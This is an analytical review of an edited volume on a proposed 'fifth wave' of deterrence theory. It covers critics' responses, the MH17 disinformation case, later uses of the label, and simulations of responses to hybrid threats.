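The editors observe that political scientists and strategists gain little professionally from the early work of searching archives and interviewing decision-makers, while historians tend to study particular conflicts rather than a concept such as deterrence. They call for different career incentives and for funding that rewards work across disciplines. As an example of what such work can achieve, they cite the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer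 at home for backing down from a public threat. They regard the study as a turning point in a largely abstract debate.

Money and incentives won't give researchers access to secret records, though. The most distinctive fifth-wave topics are Russian and Chinese strategy, cyber operations and hybrid threats, and most of the records that would show why a leader held back in these areas are secret. Researchers may have to wait decades for the kind of evidence that Lebow and Stein used, or begin with less important cases whose participants are willing to talk.

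### How well does the argument hold up?

The editors misnumber two of the waves in the text just before their table, but the mistake does not affect their argument. They attribute game theory to the first wave and case studies to the second, whereas the table and the Preface put them in the second and third. *Deterrence in the 21st century* (Tsetsos 2020), a study from the Bundeswehr University Munich, uses the same numbering as the table.

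The editors sort the waves partly by problem and partly by method, but they never say whether a new wave needs both. If a new problem is enough, they have a good case, because Knopf defined the fourth wave largely by rogue states and terrorism, and a nuclear power that uses hackers and proxies is a different problem. If a wave also needs a new method, their case is weak, because "partly exploratory, partly empirical" could describe almost any period of research.

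The starting date is also doubtful. The editors begin the fifth wave in 2010, the year Knopf's article on the fourth appeared, although they say in the Preface that the geopolitical context changed some four years later. Other scholars define the waves differently. Prior (2018), in *Resilience*, had already used "fifth wave" for the growing role of resilience in deterrence. Avance, Cooley and colleagues (2023), in *United States Deterrence Policy*, also start the fifth wave in 2010, but they organise the waves around changes in American policy and put game theory in the first wave. These differences suggest that the label is mainly a convenient way to divide up history, though they don't refute the editors.

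The overlap with the fourth wave weakens the editors' case more. In their table, they say that fourth-wave scholars worked across several disciplines, including psychology, and linked deterrence to compellence. They list criminology among the influences on the fifth wave, but Wilner, in *Deterrence by De-legitimization in the Information Environment*, includes it in the fourth, along with computer science and research on cyber insecurity. Wilner, a contributor to the editors' volume, also notes that fourth-wave scholars were already studying delegitimisation and cumulative deterrence.

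Some of the remaining differences, such as multipolarity, are changes in the world rather than in theory. Others are less new than they look. Kahn's escalation ladder, for example, was a second-wave theory about limiting a war already under way, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the second wave dealt only with deterrence outside war. The editors' best argument that the fifth wave is new is that scholars now study all these actors, domains and phases of conflict together. That may well be a new subject, but a theory would also have to explain how these affect one another, as Aarten begins to do for India and Pakistan.

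The most serious problem is how the editors selected their evidence. They chose themes that mirror many of Morgan's and follow the debates of the previous decade, then treated the resulting chapters as evidence of where the field was heading. A book with chapters on cyber operations, AI, resilience and insurgents will look varied whether or not research as a whole has changed. Several chapters survey large bodies of other people's work, which partly answers this objection. Those surveys show that research on the new topics exists, but not that it has displaced older work or grown faster.

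A count of publications would be a better test. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 of 200 articles on deterrence dealt with several domains in the 2000s, and 90 of 300 did in the 2010s. The share would have doubled from 15 to 30 per cent, which would support the editors' claim. If it had stayed at 15 per cent, 45 of the 300 later articles would still have dealt with several domains, more than enough to fill a book.

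## How did reviewers and later researchers respond?

Phillip Pattee and Jan-Leendert Voetelink recommended the book with only mild objections. Michael Rühle, who headed NATO's work on hybrid challenges, also recommended it, but doubted that its central ideas work.

### Rühle's objection

Rühle reviewed the book in NATO Review, the alliance's magazine, in April 2021. He called it "most timely" and a solid primer, and thought the editors had largely succeeded in exploring deterrence from its core to its outer limits. Sweijs's institute, HCSS, reposted the full review, including its criticisms.

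Rühle mainly criticises Sweijs and Zilincik's chapter on cross-domain deterrence, which he regards as the centrepiece. He calls it a must-read but complains that it gives "no indications that any of these conceptual refinements actually work". A long list of measures a government could take against an opponent, such as sanctions or cyberattacks, doesn't show that the opponent would hold back. Rühle says determined hybrid aggressors have proved fairly immune to such measures. They don't weigh costs and benefits as Western governments expect, and governments find many of the measures nearly impossible to apply coherently.

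Rühle had made much of this case before the book came out. In an April 2020 essay, he accepted that deterrence could in principle work outside the military sphere, but doubted that governments would carry out their threats over minor attacks. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cyberattack does damage worth 3 and that sanctions in reply would cost the defender's own exporters 5. The attacker can compare these figures too and may conclude that the sanctions won't come. By the logic of cumulative deterrence, the defender would still gain from imposing them if that prevented two more attacks of the same size, but it would need some reason to believe that the sanctions would prevent those attacks.

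The 2020 essay also questioned the assumption that attackers stop once they are exposed. It warned against expecting too much of deterrence, because a strategy meant to prevent every cut cable and hacked phone is bound to fail somewhere. Restrictive deterrence, as Israel practises it, partly answers this objection because it is not meant to stop every attack.

Osinga and Sweijs concede much of this. They call the evidence thin and worry about stretching the concept, so the disagreement is mostly about what to do next. They want case studies that show which measures work and when. Rühle expected further research to expose the limits of deterrence, and thought resilience might prove more useful against most non-military threats because it is based on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. But he predicted that fifth-wave research would improve as scholars replaced terms like "hybrid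 actor" with the names of real countries and groups, which is roughly what the book's chapters on Russia, China and Iran do.

Rühle's own evidence is incomplete, though, because analysts see the attacks that deterrence failed to stop but usually find no trace of those it prevented. The persistence of hybrid attacks therefore doesn't show how often threats fail. He judges nuclear deterrence more favourably, and finds Paul van Hooft's chapter on the American nuclear umbrella too alarmist, partly because extended deterrence "appears to work pretty well in practice". He infers that from the absence of attacks, which is the kind of evidence Freedman warned about.

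### The MH17 case

Rühle's other main criticism concerns Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. On 17 July 2014 a Russian Buk missile shot down the airliner over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board, about two-thirds of them Dutch. Investigators later traced the launcher to a Russian brigade based in Kursk.

Russian officials and state media blamed Ukraine for the downing of Flight MH17. Van Doorn and Brinkel recount in *Deterrence, Resilience, and the Shooting Down of Flight MH17* that a supposed Spanish air traffic controller tweeted within two days that a Ukrainian fighter jet was responsible. The Twitter account was fake, but a senior Russian general endorsed the theory at a press conference on 21 July. When evidence emerged of a surface-to-air missile, Russian outlets switched to blaming a Ukrainian missile. They also tried to discredit the investigators.

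Van Doorn and Brinkel argue that such campaigns aim to spread distrust and division, so a resilient society should have trust, social bonds and a credible account of events. They interviewed people closely involved in the Dutch response and collected survey results. Trust in the government rose from 46 to 61 per cent shortly after the disaster. Family counsellors helped keep the bereaved relatives together, and thousands of people stood on bridges over the motorway as the hearses passed. In a May 2018 poll, 52 per cent of respondents held the Russian army responsible, 22 per cent the separatists and 5 per cent the Ukrainian army.

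These figures are decent evidence that few Dutch people believed the Russian accounts, but weaker evidence that the government's conduct was the reason. According to the chapter, the share of people who viewed the government's handling of the case favourably fell from 45 per cent in 2015 to 35 per cent in 2018, yet very few blamed Ukraine even then.

In their last sentence, van Doorn and Brinkel call the case "a prime example" of resilience deterring an opponent from running effective campaigns of disruption. Rühle calls this "analytical overstretch". He argues that seeing through one rather clumsy campaign is different from deterring the next, and asks whether Moscow would really refrain from lying after a similar tragedy. One could stress the word "effective" and defend the sentence as claiming only that future campaigns would fail, but that would describe a good defence, which an opponent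 can keep testing.

The chapter's own evidence supports Rühle. Russian sources issued new messages whenever the investigators published a report, and van Doorn and Brinkel remark that Russian institutions seemed to spread disinformation regardless of the effect on their reputations. This may be because the Dutch were not the main audience. A troll factory in St Petersburg sent at least 65,000 tweets blaming Ukraine in the first two days, most of them in Russian.

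In the earlier example, an attack has a 0.6 chance of gaining 10 and loses the attacker 4 either way, so it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2. Suppose 8 of the 10 come from persuading Russians and 2 from persuading the Dutch. If Dutch society becomes completely immune, the attack is still worth 0.6 × 8 − 4 = 0.8, which is better than doing nothing.

Rühle has a similar complaint about the chapter by Jörg Noll, Osman Bojang and Sebastiaan Rietjens, which compares how Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania view the NATO forces stationed there. He says that what matters is what deters Russia. This is a little harsh, because they argue that differing views endanger the alliance's solidarity, and a Russian government that noticed a split might well doubt NATO's resolve. But that too is a claim about Russian perceptions, and neither chapter's evidence comes from the Russian side.

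### Two milder reviews

Pattee, a retired US Navy commander who teaches at the Army Command and General Staff College, reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly. He found no weak articles in it and wanted to see it on professional reading lists. He liked its neutral tone and said that Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping might find something useful in it. He complained about length and order. He thought the conclusion summarised every chapter so well that he advised readers who know the theory to start there, and he thought some of that material belonged in the preface.

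Pattee also says that none of the articles recommends a policy. This is an exaggeration, since Jakobsen, for one, tells peacekeepers how to build a credible threat. Pattee's more interesting remark is that practice comes before theory throughout the book. Officials may find that they already do most of what it describes, and Pattee replies that theory is supposed to draw on past practice to improve future practice. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the fifth wave sound more like a record of what governments were already trying than a new theory. Pattee doesn't say whether he thinks the editors proved that a new wave had begun.

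Voetelink, a retired Dutch lieutenant colonel, wrote in the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator (2021) that the book's broad approach captured the complexity of deterrence better than older work had. He credited the editors with making the chapters consistent in length, structure and terminology. He also repeated their warning that the research lacks empirical evidence and could stall.

His one substantial criticism follows from that consistency. The chapters complement each other rather than forming a debate, and he wonders what happened to conflicting findings, since he saw none. The contributors do disagree in places. Lindelauf, for example, has more faith in machine advice than Wilner and Babb do. But they don't answer each other, even though they had met for a workshop in Breda, so readers have to work out for themselves which view the evidence supports. The lack of debate also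 makes the field look more united than it may be, which makes the idea of a single wave seem more plausible.

### Other uses of the fifth-wave label

The term "fifth wave" was already in use when Osinga and Sweijs adopted it, and other writers used it differently. Prior, writing at ETH Zurich in 2018, applied it to resilience. He argued that modern threats come from loose, unpredictable networks, so defenders should put less effort into preventing each attack and more into adapting and recovering. He also argued that attackers who find no suitable targets will be discouraged. In his account, the fifth wave is mainly a development of deterrence by denial, whereas Osinga and Sweijs treat resilience as one instrument among several.

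Prior noted that resilience can deter only if the opponent notices it, so someone has to measure it. As an experiment, he combined figures on democracy, trust in government and sustainable development into an index. The United States was one of the few countries whose score rose between 2015 and 2017, which included Russia's interference in its 2016 election. Prior called the index very simple and didn't present it as a test of deterrence. Still, like the MH17 surveys, it measures only the defender.

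Others doubted that there was a distinct fifth wave. MCDC (2019), a project on hybrid warfare involving 14 Western countries and the EU, suggested that governments might not need to revise their deterrence toolkits fundamentally, because hybrid warfare combines known strategies and tactics. In May 2020, Tsetsos called the fifth wave a "hotchpotch". But he thought resilience was a promising replacement for much of deterrence theory, and claimed that a state that withstands one hybrid attack makes a second far less likely. Rühle rejects almost the same inference in the MH17 case, so even critics of the label disagree about what resilience does.

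After the book came out, Sean Monaghan described a "potential fifth wave" of deterrence theory and practice in *Deterring hybrid threats* (2022), written for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE), a Helsinki body that serves EU and NATO countries. He expects the whole of society to use the future tools of deterrence, with the military and government doing less. Rühle had doubted this approach in 2020. He argued that governments implement classic deterrence, and that a plan that also relies on banks and private companies cannot achieve as much as promised.

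Monaghan's use of the term is better treated as parallel to the editors' use, not as evidence that they influenced him, because Prior and others had used it before the editors did. The same goes for the history of American deterrence policy by Avance and colleagues, which also counts five waves.

Wilner quotes the editors' conclusion in a chapter for another book called *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, published by the University of Calgary Press. He co-wrote the chapter on artificial intelligence in Osinga and Sweijs's book, so he is not an independent judge, but even he doesn't fully endorse their conclusion. He writes that whether and how deterrence entered a fifth wave is "still up for debate", and that it will take more research and time to tell. He then calls his own chapter, on deterring the malicious use of information, an example of fifth-wave scholarship, though he also describes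 it as speculative and as spanning two waves. Scholars can apparently use the label without agreeing that the wave exists.

### The search for evidence

The closest thing to a practical trial comes from Hybrid CoE, which trained more than 200 practitioners between 2020 and 2023 and ran seven tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined crisis and plan their response. Rusinaitė (2025), in *Turning strategy into praxis*, drew three lessons from watching them. She takes her account of entanglement from Sweijs and Zilincik's chapter, so one of the book's ideas reached people who plan policy.

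Entanglement didn't do well. Participants were reluctant to create ties with an aggressive opponent and preferred to cut the ones they had. One compared it to trying to "entangle a fox in a henhouse". Rusinaitė argues that a large, hostile state may read the necessary concessions as weakness, and cites Germany's energy trade with Russia. The trade gave Russia something to lose, but it didn't prevent the annexation of Crimea or the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russia used it as a weapon by cutting gas supplies to try to stop sanctions. She thinks entanglement has better prospects with smaller states and with intermediaries, which planners tend to overlook.

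The second lesson concerns escalation, which Western officials wanted to avoid, so they relied heavily on resilience, which threatens nobody. Rusinaitė believes that resilience without any threat of punishment can encourage an aggressive opponent, because it never learns that the defender is prepared to push back. She partly blames mirror imaging, which the editors had warned against. If she is right, Tsetsos's strategy of simply absorbing attacks could invite more of them.

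Her remaining lesson is that the strategy depends on who takes part. Security ministries tend to favour punishment, and a trade ministry may resist export restrictions. Officials outside the defence ministry sometimes guessed that buying a weapons system takes a couple of months, when it can take years.

The exercises are good evidence of how Western officials plan, but much weaker evidence of how opponents react, since no real opponent took part. They were also training events without a comparison group, so they can't show that a mixed team's strategy would deter better than a defence ministry's. The German case involves a real opponent, but it is a single case, and Russia might have behaved worse without the trade. Rusinaitė herself says deterrence can rarely prevent hybrid campaigns altogether and should aim to restrict them.

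In 2023, Sweijs's institute, HCSS, published *Ten Guidelines for Dealing with Hybrid Threats*, which advises small and middle powers on how to build cross-domain deterrence into their policies. HCSS acknowledges that defenders struggle to design measures that hurt a particular opponent and to communicate them convincingly in advance, and that they don't understand well how a response might escalate.

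Sweijs has since kept to the main position of 2020. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026), Sweijs and his co-authors still recommend a broad strategy of dissuasion that includes assurance, norms and entanglement, and describe deterrence below the threshold of war as cumulative. They also write that the impact of existing measures is unclear and that there are no agreed principles or guidelines for successful cross-domain responses. HCSS had published ten of its own three years earlier.

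They try to get around the shortage of evidence with a simulation in which a defender chooses among five measures against a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Policy experts and published research supply estimates of what each measure costs, how much it reduces the damage and how likely it is to dissuade the attacker. The model picks the measure with the best expected result for the defender, and the researchers run 1,000 variants to see which estimates matter most. The table gives a simplified version with invented numbers, in which the defender's expected loss is the cost of the measure plus the chance of an attack times the damage.

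| Measure | Cost | Chance of attack | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| Threat of sanctions | 2 | 0.3 | 20 | 8 |
| Faster recovery | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Threat of sanctions, if it deters better | 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 6 |

Faster recovery works better than the threat if the threat cuts the chance of attack to 0.3, but worse if the threat cuts it to 0.2. The ranking therefore depends on how well the threat deters, which nobody has measured. Running many variants is a useful way to show how sensitive the ranking is to that estimate, but it can't establish which estimate is right.

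In a second version, the attacker also chooses whether to act. Vonk and colleagues assume that, apart from each side's direct costs, whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose the attack costs the attacker 12. With no countermeasure, the attacker gains 20 − 12 = 8, so it attacks. With faster recovery, it would get 10 − 12 = −2, so it holds back. Resilience deters in this example because any damage the defender avoids reduces the attacker's gain by the same amount. That may describe some attacks on a power grid fairly well, but it fits the MH17 campaign poorly if Moscow's main gain was among Russians, whom Dutch resilience could not affect.
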